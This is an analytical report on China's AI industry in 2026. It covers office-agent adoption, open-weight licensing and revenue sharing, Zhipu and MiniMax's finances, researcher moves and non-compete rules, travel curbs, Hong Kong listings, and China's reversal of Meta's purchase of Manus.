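The internet companies have also followed the startups into paid work software. In October 2026 Alibaba's office agent had 46.7 million monthly users, Tencent's WorkBuddy had 36.7 million and ByteDance's Doubao Work had 19.3 million, according to 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November that WorkBuddy's annualized revenue had passed $500 million, based on its latest seven days of sales, as Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026) reported. One good week can inflate such a figure, but if it holds, WorkBuddy alone already earns half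 of what all of Moonshot was earning in August. Moving into agents may have shielded the startups from the internet companies for only a year or two.

### Open weights in place of an app

A startup that publishes its model's weights can reach developers around the world without an app or a sales force. A developer who likes the model may then pay the startup to run it, which is easier than renting the machines. This became the usual approach after R1, and Moonshot adopted it in July 2025 with Kimi K2. MiniMax says its video model H3, released in July 2026, was downloaded more than 24 million times in its first month.

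Downloads bring in no money by themselves, as Moonshot found with Cursor, an American coding tool. In March 2026 Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Users worked it out, and a Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss", Gordon reports. Moonshot said that Cursor had used K2.5 legitimately, through a commercial arrangement with the hosting company Fireworks AI. Being chosen by a leading American company was good publicity for Moonshot, but Cursor kept the customers. Under K2.5's licence, even very large commercial users only had to display the model's name.

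Moonshot set stricter terms for K3. A company that sells access to K3 and earns more than $20 million from it within 12 months has to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026). The clause, as 杨 describes it, doesn't set a revenue-sharing rate, but Reuters reported in August that Moonshot was discussing a 30% share of revenue with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

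A deal on those terms would suit Moonshot well. If Amazon sold $100 million of K3 access, Moonshot would receive $30 million at almost no expense. Zhipu keeps only about 25% of its revenue from model access after paying for computing. At that margin, Moonshot would have to sell about $122 million of K3 access itself to make as much. It would also have to find the chips, which it was already short of in July.

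K3's size makes the licence easier to enforce. Dina reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That is more than the memory of a server with eight H200 chips. Few customers can run K3 on their own machines, so most will go to a large host that Moonshot can identify. Competition from free models weakens the licence, because a host that doesn't want to give up 30% can promote DeepSeek's models instead. Small hosts below the threshold owe nothing.

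Some developers are already less willing to release their best models openly. By April 2026, both Alibaba and Zhipu had released some of their newest models without publishing the weights, at least at first.

### Revenue and losses

Zhipu and MiniMax publish accounts because they are listed in Hong Kong, where annual accounts must be audited but half-year ones need not be. Moonshot's figures come from unnamed people who have seen what it told investors. The adjusted losses exclude items such as shares given to staff as pay and changes in the book value of investors' special shares.

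| Company | Period | Revenue | Growth | Net loss | Adjusted loss | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 2025 | 724 million yuan ($105 million) | 132% | 4.7 billion yuan | about 3.2 billion yuan | Audited |
| Zhipu | First half of 2026 | 954 million yuan ($142 million) | 400% | 2.07 billion yuan | 1.96 billion yuan | Company filing, no audit required |
| Zhipu | August 2026 | $1.6 billion | 60% since early July | – | – | Annualized, unaudited |
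| MiniMax | 2025 | $79 million | 159% | $1.87 billion | $250 million | Audited |
| MiniMax | First half of 2026 | $117 million | 283% | $358 million | $293 million | Company filing, no audit required |
| MiniMax | August 2026 | over $800 million | – | – | – | Annualized, unaudited |
| Moonshot | June 2026 | $300 million | 50% since April | – | – | Annualized, leaked |
| Moonshot | August 2026 | over $1 billion | more than 230% since June | – | – | Annualized, leaked |

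(Growth is over the same period a year earlier unless the table gives another date.)

ARR, the English abbreviation the companies use for their annualized figures, can mean either recurring subscription revenue, which is fairly stable, or any recent revenue projected over a year, according to 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026). 虎嗅's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) reports that Zhipu's managers calculated their figure by multiplying August's revenue by 12. August's revenue was therefore about $133 million, nearly as much as in the whole first half. Revenue has grown, but customers who pay by use can leave at any time, and one month doesn't show whether they will stay.

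The net losses are also misleading because they fell while the companies' adjusted losses, which are closer to what the businesses themselves cost to run, grew. MiniMax's net loss fell by 11%, so headlines such as Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026) were accurate, but its adjusted loss more than doubled. Zhipu's adjusted loss grew by about 12%.

DeepSeek had revenue of about 475 million yuan ($70 million) in the first seven months of 2026, 晚点LatePost reports, citing The Information. That was roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025 but less than MiniMax's revenue for six months, even though DeepSeek has far more users.

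### Whether sales can pay for training

In the first half of 2026, neither Zhipu nor MiniMax came close to covering its research spending with gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of serving customers. Zhipu's gross profit was about 250 million yuan, or 12% of the 2.13 billion it spent on research and development. MiniMax's was $20.8 million, or 7% of the $297 million it spent. MiniMax's gross profit didn't even cover its selling costs, which had fallen to $27 million.

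Growth alone wasn't closing the gap between gross profit and research spending. 虎嗅 notes that Zhipu's gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan from a year earlier, while its research spending rose by 540 million. A developer can't simply hold down this spending until sales catch up, because it would soon lose customers to competitors that kept training better models.

August looks much better for Zhipu. The table compares that month's revenue with each company's average monthly research spending in the first half, assuming margins did not change.

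| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| August revenue | about 900 million yuan | about $67 million |
| Margin in the first half | 24.6% | 17.9% |
| Gross profit at that margin | about 220 million yuan | about $12 million |
| Average monthly research spending | 355 million yuan | $49 million |
| Share covered | 62% | 24% |
| Margin needed to cover all of it | about 40% | about 74% |

(Zhipu's margin is for model access only, the business that the August figure describes.)

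Zhipu's margin may already be near 40%. The company says its cost of processing a token fell by about 80% over the half-year and its average price doubled. Together, those changes would cut its processing cost per yuan of revenue by about 90%, far more than its half-year margin of 24.6% reflects. Either most of the improvement came too late to affect the half-year average, or the two figures cover different mixes of models. The second-half accounts should show which explanation is right.

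Research budgets will grow. Zhipu is training a larger model, and in July it raised about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) from investors. That would fund about six years of research at the rate it spent in the first half of the year, but it presumably plans to spend the money much faster. MiniMax also sold shares in July, and the proceeds would cover about two years of its research at its first-half rate.

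Dina wrote in July that open weights were proving a hard way to make money, and the latest accounts show that it is still hard to cover training costs that way. Zhipu has the best chance of paying for its own research soon, if prices hold. Moonshot's revenue is growing even faster, but the company has published neither its margin nor its losses. These companies earn money for training by selling computing time on their own models, with the free weights serving as advertising. That leaves them exposed to another price war, because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance could again sell the same service at a loss once they have chips to spare.

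## How researchers move between startups and internet companies

In 2023 and 2024, many researchers left the internet companies for the new startups. This reversed in 2025, when several startups gave up on large models and the internet companies hired their people. By 2026, the internet companies were mostly hiring researchers from one another, while some of their senior staff left to start companies again.

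### Leaving for the startups

Baidu lost the most people in the first hiring rush. *AI人才3次大迁徙* ("Three great migrations of AI talent") (徐, 2026) reports that Baidu had assigned several hundred people to its Ernie chatbot in early 2023, and that rivals soon began recruiting them. One recruiter recalled candidates from the Ernie team getting offers of 2 million, 3 million and 5 million yuan from different companies. Baichuan hired a good part of its first core team from Baidu's language and search groups. StepFun hired engineers from Baidu's cloud division who knew how to spread a job over many machines.

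In October 2023 Baidu's Robin Li told the industry to compete on applications instead of models. The same recruiter estimates that 70–80% of the pretraining staff for Baidu's Ernie model left in 2024. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from raw data.) Recruiters earn more when more people change jobs, so the estimate may be high.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Kuaishou lost people to startups too. Jia Yangqing, an Alibaba vice president, left in March 2023 and founded Lepton AI in the United States. Wang Changhu, who had led visual technology at ByteDance, founded the video company Aishi that year. Cao reported in *ByteDance and Kuaishou see exodus of top AI experts to new ventures* that Yang Hongxia, who worked on language models at ByteDance, and Fu Ruiji, a technical leader at Kuaishou, left in 2024 to prepare their own ventures.

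Meanwhile, the big companies were hiring heavily. From mid-2023, ByteDance set almost no limit on recruiting for its model team and told headhunters which teams at Alibaba and Baidu it wanted people from. Alibaba mostly trained graduates itself.

### The return to large companies

Baichuan turned to medicine in early 2025 and stopped training general models. Chen Weipeng, the co-founder in charge of its models, left that March, and Xie Jian, its technical co-founder, left in July. 01.AI lost its head of pretraining, Gu Xuemei, after moving most of its training staff into a joint laboratory with Alibaba. 徐 reports that ByteDance and Tencent hired most of the people who left as a result of these changes. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* summarises a Chinese article on why young researchers, including a developer of DeepSeek-V2, chose big companies. The article's explanations include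 the collapse of the 2023 startup boom.

| Date | Researcher | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Zhou Chang | Alibaba, technical lead of Qwen | ByteDance |
| November 2025 | Luo Fuli | DeepSeek | Xiaomi, head of the MiMo laboratory |
| Late 2025 | Wang Bingxuan | DeepSeek | Tencent, Hunyuan team |
| December 2025 | Yao Shunyu | OpenAI | Tencent, chief AI scientist |
| March 2026 | Lin Junyang | Alibaba, technical lead of Qwen | Founded Pragmatik Labs |
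| April 2026 | Guo Daya | DeepSeek | ByteDance, one of the leaders of its agent work |

(For Yao the date is that of his appointment, and for Lin that of his departure.)

Luo Fuli helped develop DeepSeek-V2, the cheap model that set off the 2024 price war, and later moved to Xiaomi to run a laboratory. A recruiter told Xu (徐) that the chance to run a laboratory is about the only kind of offer that still improves on what core staff at DeepSeek or Moonshot already have.

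Yao Shunyu came to Tencent from OpenAI, where he had worked on agents, so Tencent gained American experience without taking a researcher from a Chinese startup. Tencent put him in charge of its language models and the computing systems behind them, and he reports partly to the company's president, according to DoNews. In June 2026 Yao said he had joined because Tencent's managers were frank about what they did badly and ran the company on trust instead of metrics. He also said that Tencent had many products that could use a model, 华尔街见闻 reported. He was speaking on stage with a senior Tencent executive, so he was unlikely to say much about money.

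Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, left the team on 4 March 2026. He had long argued for publishing models openly, and some people inside Alibaba had come to doubt this strategy, according to 凤凰网's account of a Bloomberg report. The day after he left, Alibaba's chief executive said the company would keep releasing open models and spend more on AI research, DoNews reported. In August Lin announced Pragmatik Labs, a Shanghai company that develops agents for software and physical machines. The venture firms Gaorong and HSG led its first funding round. Tencent and a fund owned by the Shanghai government also invested, according to *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money* (Dina, 2026).

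Lin was one of more than 100 senior engineers and executives who left the large internet companies in the year to November 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) attributes the count to the Chinese outlet Tech Planet. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed division alone, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. Tencent also had trouble keeping people. It merged its model teams under Yao in July, and in November Pang Tianyu, a chief research scientist on its Hunyuan models, resigned after less than nine months.

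The founders who left in 2026 have mostly avoided building general models. Qi Junyuan, who had run the desktop version of ByteDance's Doubao, raised hundreds of millions of dollars for a company that makes agents. Huang Wenhao left the startup 01.AI, where he was a vice president for algorithms, then led model evaluation at ByteDance's Seed and quit in 2026 to start his own company.

### Why they move

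ChinaTechNews reports that in late 2025 a large company, which it doesn't name, offered core engineers at the leading model startups three times their salaries. The startups had to raise pay to around 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) a year to keep them. That is now a common package, in cash and shares, for a core specialist with three to five years' experience at ByteDance's Seed, DeepSeek or Moonshot. Recruiters say a senior DeepSeek researcher won't consider less than 20 million. DoNews reported in a December 2025 headline that Tencent was offering ByteDance's researchers double pay.

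Paying a hundred people 10 million yuan each would cost 1 billion yuan a year. That is nearly a quarter of Zhipu's annual research spending at its first-half 2026 rate, and Zhipu still has to pay for computing. Tencent could afford the same hundred people far more easily.

Startups can use shares to compete with these offers. PEdaily's *DeepSeek无人创业* ("Nobody at DeepSeek starts a company", 2026) reports that DeepSeek has given options to its important and long-serving staff. After the autumn round valued the company at about 600 billion yuan, a 0.01% stake would be worth 60 million yuan on paper, or three years' pay at the 20 million yuan rate. Before 2026 no outside investor had valued DeepSeek, so its staff couldn't easily compare their options with a cash offer. Luo, Wang and Guo all left before the first round closed, and few departures have become known since. The timing is consistent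 with the options persuading people to stay, but DeepSeek's new investors also had a reason not to recruit its staff, because Liang Wenfeng had told them that he regarded a stable team as a core interest that he couldn't compromise on.

A weak share price can drive people out of a listed company. A recruiter of senior staff at one of the big companies told 徐 that shares make up more than half the pay of core technical staff at such companies, and blamed Kuaishou's weak share price for the early loss of its language-model team. A recruiter told PEdaily that some senior employees now ask venture investors, through intermediaries, what they would be worth as founders, and resign only if the figure is high enough.

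The choice of research matters most to pretraining researchers. Only about a dozen Chinese companies still fund large-scale pretraining, a recruiter told Tech Planet, and 徐 reports that hiring for it has fallen 30–40% from its peak. Few pretraining specialists want to switch to post-training, which they tend to see as a step down. Some have left large companies for smaller teams that do only research. DeepSeek attracts such people with a flat structure in which researchers answer directly to Liang, and it sets no formal performance targets.

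Large companies can offer researchers more chips, but not always more freedom to use them. At Alibaba, customers took up most of the computing power that Lin's team had. At a conference in January 2026, Yao said that Chinese researchers "still prefer to work on safer problems", such as pretraining, which others have already shown to work. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), few take on long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether a method exists. Yao attributed this to culture and the business climate, so moving to another Chinese employer may not change it much.

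### What a company gets by hiring one person

A researcher who changes jobs brings knowledge that published papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how the old team cleaned its data. Yao said in June that good infrastructure and data were the important part of Tencent's new model and that the algorithms were comparatively simple. If he is right, experienced engineers take the knowledge that is hardest to copy from a paper with them when they change jobs.

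The most striking case is Xiaomi, whose MiMo-V2.5 was ahead of DeepSeek's models on OpenRouter about eight months after Luo arrived. She doesn't deserve all the credit, since Xiaomi also had money, a team and DeepSeek's published methods.

Losing a few researchers rarely causes a Chinese startup to fail, because when an internet company hires one person at a time, the startup keeps its models, customers and remaining staff. But it gets no payment, unlike the startups in American deals where a large company hired the leaders together and paid for a licence. DeepSeek lost Luo and several colleagues and then raised 156 billion yuan. In June 2026 it said it was trying to at least double the size of every department. At Baichuan, the mass departures came after the company decided to give up general models, which the people who left had joined to work on.

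### Non-compete agreements

China's Labour Contract Law allows agreements that stop departing staff from joining a competitor or starting a rival business for up to two years, but only for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty to keep secrets. The employer must pay compensation for each month of the ban. If the contract gives no figure, a worker who has respected the ban can claim 30% of their average pay over the previous year. In September 2025 the labour ministry recommended paying at least 30%, and at least half for bans of more than a year. The same month, the Supreme People's Court told judges not to enforce a ban on anyone who never had access to confidential material. This is unlikely to help the head of a model team, who will have had such access.

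California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce such bans on employees. Chinese researchers face a legal risk that their American counterparts mostly don't, but the best known of them have still changed jobs. Chinese media reported in November 2024 that Alibaba had taken Zhou Chang to arbitration over his non-compete agreement after he left for ByteDance. It is unclear how the case ended, but 徐 still names him as the leading example of ByteDance's early hires from its rivals. Lin announced his company only five months after leaving Alibaba, and it is unclear whether he was under a ban.

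The agreements are a weak barrier partly because a rival willing to triple a researcher's salary can also afford to cover a penalty. Even if a researcher's whole 10 million yuan package counted as pay, a year's compensation at 30% would come to 3 million yuan. The agreements probably do more to hold ordinary engineers, who would be ruined by a lawsuit and whose new employers wouldn't cover the costs.

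### Limits on foreign travel

Since 2026, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Companies have asked some researchers to hand over their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, which says the practice began at DeepSeek in early 2026. However, The Information had described passport controls there in March 2025. By September, some executives' spouses and children also needed permission to travel, according to Internetua's account of a later Bloomberg report.

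Under Article 4 of a regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026, the commerce ministry and other central departments can forbid a Chinese citizen to leave the country if that person has broken rules on exporting technology in a way that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security" (Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). The article sets no maximum length for such a ban, though it caps two other kinds at three years.

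The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) point out that the regulation creates no general requirement for permission to leave, and that a person's job or employer alone is not grounds for a ban. The approvals Bloomberg describes go further, because they apply to people for the work they do and require no violation. They seem to rest on informal instructions, which are harder to challenge. The formal rule also gives officials wide discretion. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the activities it covers "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, links Article 4 to the reported exit ban on the chief executive of Manus, an agent startup that Meta tried to buy.

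These limits make it harder for foreign companies to hire leading researchers out of China, but they don't stop ByteDance from hiring them from DeepSeek. If anything, they strengthen the big Chinese employers, since researchers who can't easily go abroad have fewer offers to compare. The limits could also backfire, as Bloomberg's later report suggests that people with global ambitions may now leave early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to stop. Chinese researchers in California who are thinking of following Yao home also have to consider that they may not be free to travel afterwards.

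### Where leading Chinese researchers work

Nobody has published a proper sample of moves between Chinese startups and internet companies. The counts above come from recruiters and journalists, who notice famous people and seldom report on those who stay. Calculating a turnover rate from the nearly 70 departures from Seed would require knowing the division's size. PEdaily found that DeepSeek appears to have lost few people relative to the number of contributors listed on its papers, and a recruiter told Tech Planet that Moonshot's staff are similarly stable.

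There are better data on which country researchers work in, though they predate almost everything else in this section. The think tank MacroPolo sampled researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field. Between 2019 and 2022, the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%.

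*The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers moving back to China. But a Carnegie Endowment study of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China's share has probably risen more because young researchers stay than because established ones come home. DeepSeek's staff fit that explanation. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of 201 people who wrote DeepSeek's papers from January 2024 to February 2025, and 111 had studied and worked only in China.

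## Stock market listings and the block on foreign buyers

On paper, Alibaba's stake in Moonshot is worth several times what it cost, but Alibaba gets no cash until someone buys the shares. Every investor in an AI model startup has the same problem, because companies that lose money pay no dividends. An investor can sell to another private investor, wait for the startup to list on a stock exchange, or hope that a larger company buys the startup. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered Meta to give up a startup it had already bought, which almost ruled out American buyers.

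### How investors get their money back

A venture fund usually has about ten years to return money to its backers, and Chinese funds often have less. Many Chinese investors also write a deadline into their contract with a startup. If the startup hasn't listed or found a buyer by then, it must buy back their shares, usually with interest, and sometimes the founder is personally liable. In 2024 the Financial Times cited a Shanghai law firm's estimate that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain such a clause.

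A sale and a listing can divide a startup's value differently. Suppose investors paid $1 billion for preferred stock that makes up 40% of a startup, and the startup is now worth $1.5 billion. In a sale, the investors can take their $1 billion back first, which leaves $500 million for the founders and staff. In a listing, preferred stock normally turns into ordinary shares, so the investors' 40% is worth $600 million and the founders and staff hold $900 million. If the startup is worth $2.5 billion or more, the split is the same either way.

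Founders of a struggling startup therefore tend to prefer a listing, and its investors may prefer a sale. The option to list also helps a founder who wants to sell, because a buyer has to offer more than the startup would fetch on the stock market. If a startup can't list or sell to a foreign buyer, only a handful of Chinese internet companies could pay billions for it. Several of them already own shares in it and compete with it, and they would have little reason to offer a good price.

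### Zhipu and MiniMax go public

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on consecutive days in January 2026. Neither made a profit, but since 2023 Hong Kong has let unprofitable technology companies list if they are valuable enough. MiniMax had less than HK$250 million in revenue in 2024, so it counted as "pre-commercial" (the P in its stock name) and needed a market value of at least HK$8 billion, or about $1 billion.

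| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 8 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| Price of the new shares | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Money raised | HK$4.35 billion ($558 million) | HK$4.82 billion ($619 million) |
| Price at the end of the first day | HK$131.50 (up 13%) | HK$345 (up 109%) |
| Market value at that price | HK$58 billion ($7.4 billion) | HK$105 billion ($13.5 billion) |
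| Market value on 20 February | over HK$300 billion | over HK$300 billion |
| Latest market value | $66 billion, early September | about HK$93 billion ($12 billion), July |

Zhipu's latest value comes from China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). That value is about nine times what Zhipu was worth after its first day of trading and about 41 times its annualized revenue in August. MiniMax's latest value is an estimate based on the HK$268 price of the new shares it sold in July, and assumes it hasn't split its shares since listing. If the estimate is right, MiniMax lost more than two thirds of its value between February and July, while its revenue was growing fast.

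Such swings happen partly because few shares change hands. Zhipu sold only about 8.5% of the company at its listing. MiniMax sold a little under 10%, and more than half of that went to cornerstone investors who had agreed to hold their shares for six months, so only about 4% of the company was freely tradable at first. Market value is the latest share price multiplied by the total number of shares, including the great majority that nobody could have sold at that price.

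Most of Zhipu's early investors can't sell their shares until 8 January 2027. Zhipu's listed company is registered in mainland China, where company law bars the sale of shares issued before a listing for one year after trading begins. MiniMax's listed company is registered in the Cayman Islands and isn't subject to that law, but Hong Kong's rules bar the founder of a pre-commercial company from selling for two years and some large early investors for one. Zhipu's share price may well fall when the ban ends, because many holders will have large gains to protect.

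Zhipu and MiniMax have already benefited from listing. Zhipu's share sale in July raised about seven times as much as its listing, and MiniMax's raised twice as much as its own listing. A listed company can raise money in days from investors all over the world, as long as its share price holds up. Access to these investors has replaced most of what an internet company could offer the two companies as a shareholder, except chips.

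### Moonshot's application

In July 2026, days after releasing K3, Moonshot sent shareholders a resolution to approve a Hong Kong listing, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). People familiar with the matter said the company could go public within six months. They said it had been preparing since before K3 came out and chose the timing because its annualized revenue had reached $300 million.

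Approval in China was harder to get. *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构* (杨, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in August Moonshot was changing its corporate structure and bringing in investors with state backgrounds in the hope of satisfying regulators. China Mobile had already joined the May funding round. State shareholders give officials some assurance about who will own the company, though they don't guarantee approval.

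Moonshot filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in early September, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026). Hong Kong opened this option to specialist technology companies in May 2025. It allows the exchange and the securities regulator to question a company for months before its competitors see its accounts. Moonshot must still publish a prospectus before it sells shares. Alibaba's stake is probably large enough for the exchange's disclosure rules to apply, so the prospectus may show how much computing power Moonshot rents from Alibaba.

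Moonshot reportedly wanted to raise $3 billion at first. By October it wanted as much as $5 billion, Kitson reported. At a $50 billion valuation before the new money, it would be selling between 6% and 9% of the company.

On 10 September the South China Morning Post reported that Moonshot was also considering a later listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, the mainland exchange for technology companies. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributes this to Moonshot's need for cash and the long queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong. DoNews' *月之暗面拟赴港沪两地上市，估值约500亿美元* adds that AI shares in Hong Kong had been weak. The same evening, an unnamed source told a Chinese financial newspaper that the report was false. The denial is not very convincing. According to DoNews' summary, the source also denied that Moonshot was preparing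 for any public share sale, but several outlets had reported its Hong Kong application a week earlier.

A Shanghai listing would give Moonshot access to mainland savers, while a Hong Kong listing would open it to investors from around the world. Companies that the state regards as national champions usually list on the mainland first, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026). DeepSeek plans to list on Shanghai's STAR Market in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest.

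A data investigation is now the most obvious threat to Moonshot's timetable. The American developer Anthropic published a report on 10 September alleging that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been sending sensitive user data to its Claude models. China's internet regulator then began investigating both companies, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. In early October Moonshot was still aiming to list in the first quarter of 2027, but Kitson said the scrutiny made both the date and the amount uncertain. Moonshot had not listed by early December. It doesn't urgently need the money after this year's private rounds, so a delay of a few months would hurt its investors more than its research.

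### Taking apart an offshore structure

Moonshot also had to bring its ownership back to China. Like many Chinese startups with foreign backers, it had raised dollars through a holding company abroad.

These structures exist because China limits foreign ownership. A national "negative list" names the industries in which foreigners may own only part of a company or none of it. Foreigners can own up to 50% of most internet information services, although pilot zones in cities such as Beijing and Shanghai have relaxed this limit for some services. They can't own any part of an online publisher or video service. A company that offers a chatbot to the public usually needs an internet licence that is subject to these limits.

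In the usual arrangement, investors buy shares in a company in the Cayman Islands. That company owns one in Hong Kong, which in turn owns a subsidiary on the mainland. The founder and other Chinese citizens own a separate operating company, which runs the business and holds the licences. They sign contracts that pass its profits to the subsidiary and let the subsidiary direct their votes as shareholders. Lawyers call the operating company a variable interest entity, or VIE. Alibaba and Tencent both used the arrangement to list abroad, and for more than 20 years the government neither fully approved of it nor banned it.

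Moonshot hasn't published its plan for unwinding its own structure, but such a reorganisation normally goes like this:

1. The shareholders choose a mainland company to become the new parent, often the existing operating company, and agree on how much of it each of them will own.
2. Investors who are allowed to own mainland shares directly buy or receive shares in the new parent. The offshore company buys back or cancels their old ones.
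3. Foreign funds that can't or don't want to move sell out, typically to Chinese investors with yuan.
4. The subsidiary and the founder cancel the contracts between them. The group moves its patents, foreign subsidiaries and staff share options under the new parent.
5. The company and its investors settle their taxes and update their registrations with the foreign exchange authorities.
6. The parent converts into a joint-stock company, which can issue shares to the public. It then files with the securities regulator and lists in Hong Kong as a mainland company, as Zhipu did.

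Tax can make the share exchange expensive. If a foreign fund paid $100 million for shares now worth $1 billion, China could tax the $900 million gain at 10%. The fund might then owe $90 million even though it had received only new shares and no cash. Each shareholder also has to agree to the exchange, and an investor with a veto can hold out for better terms.

The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* attributes the overhaul to a new demand from Chinese regulators, but it is unclear which written rule the demand is based on. The securities regulator's March 2023 measures require Chinese companies to file with it before listing abroad, including in Hong Kong, even if they list through an offshore parent. They also let the regulator consult other ministries and stop a listing on national security grounds. They don't forbid offshore parents, and MiniMax listed through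 one in January 2026. Policy therefore seems to have become stricter between January and the summer. Officials may not have needed a new law, because they can leave an application waiting until the company changes its structure.

On 10 September DoNews reported that Moonshot had not finished its reorganisation. Moonshot had already applied to list in Hong Kong, so the exchange was presumably reviewing the application in the meantime.

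Bringing the parent company onshore also makes a later sale to a foreigner much easier to stop, because a foreign buyer has to register the purchase of a mainland parent in China. A buyer can acquire a Cayman company by signing and paying outside China, without having to register the change on the mainland, as Meta did when it bought Manus.

### How Meta bought Manus

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as booking travel or analysing financial data. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, was a Chinese startup led by Xiao Hong, and released the agent in March 2025. Unlike Moonshot and Zhipu, Manus doesn't develop foundation models. It built software around other companies' models, mostly Western ones.

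The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in April 2025 that valued Manus at about $500 million. In mid-2025 Manus moved its team to Singapore, closed most of its operations in China and cut staff, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). The move gave it easier access to American models and money, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China and American rules restrict investment in Chinese AI companies.

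By December 2025 Manus had annualized revenue of $100 million, and at the end of that month Meta bought it for more than $2 billion. Benchmark's shares had roughly quadrupled in value in eight months. The early Chinese investors, including Tencent and the venture firms HSG and ZhenFund, sold as well. For a few weeks it looked as though a team from China could move abroad and sell to an American company at a high price.

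### The order to undo the sale

China's commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to reverse it. China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026) notes that China rarely makes companies reverse a deal that has already closed.

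The legal basis was China's security review of foreign investment. Under measures in force since January 2021, an office at the NDRC screens foreign investments that might affect national security. A foreign investor who wants control of a Chinese company in important information technology or internet services, or in another key technology, must apply before the deal. The office can also review a deal that nobody reported. If it prohibits a completed investment, the buyer must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the investment. The office doesn't have to publish its reasons.

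Whether those measures covered Manus is debatable. They apply to direct and indirect foreign investment in China, but Meta had bought a company based in Singapore. The order makes sense only if Manus was still a Chinese business in some important way, for example because its engineers had developed the product in China. Officials also objected that the company had left China without their approval. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

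China could enforce the order because the people involved still had ties to the country. The founders are Chinese citizens, and the chief executive was reportedly unable to leave China. Investors such as Tencent and HSG do most of their business there. Such an order would be harder to enforce against a team with no staff, relatives or investors in China.

### Security and the fear of losing a deal

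Companies could easily avoid China's restrictions on exporting technology if opening an office in Singapore exempted them. Critics call this practice "Singapore-washing". Wendy Chang of the research institute MERICS described the case as a signal that Beijing would no longer tolerate companies getting round its rules. The United States also blocks foreign purchases of sensitive technology companies and has ordered buyers to undo completed ones. In 2019 it told the Chinese owner of the dating app Grindr to sell because of the personal data the app held.

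The security argument is weaker for Manus than it would be for a model developer, because Manus had no advanced model of its own and Meta could have hired American engineers to write similar software. Officials may have cared more about the precedent, since the next company to move might have been a model developer like Moonshot.

The objection is that the order makes it riskier to found or fund a startup in China. A foreign sale might now be reversed months after the money has arrived, and investors will pay less for shares that have fewer possible buyers. A founder who hopes to sell to an American company has a reason to leave China before writing any code. China would then lose the company as well as the money from its sale.

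The evidence so far suggests that the order has deterred foreign investors more than Chinese ones. In October Manus raised over $500 million at a reported valuation of $4 billion, about twice what Meta had paid. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) names five investors, all of them Chinese or focused on China (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Benchmark is not among them. But one popular company's funding round can't show how many founders have decided to start their companies in California instead.

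### Who owns Manus now

Meta stopped sharing data with Manus and separated the two businesses internally while the parties looked for a buyer. In June, some of Manus's original investors planned to buy it back for $2 billion and considered turning it into a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By July, Tencent was in talks to take the largest stake, according to Dina's *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* (2026).

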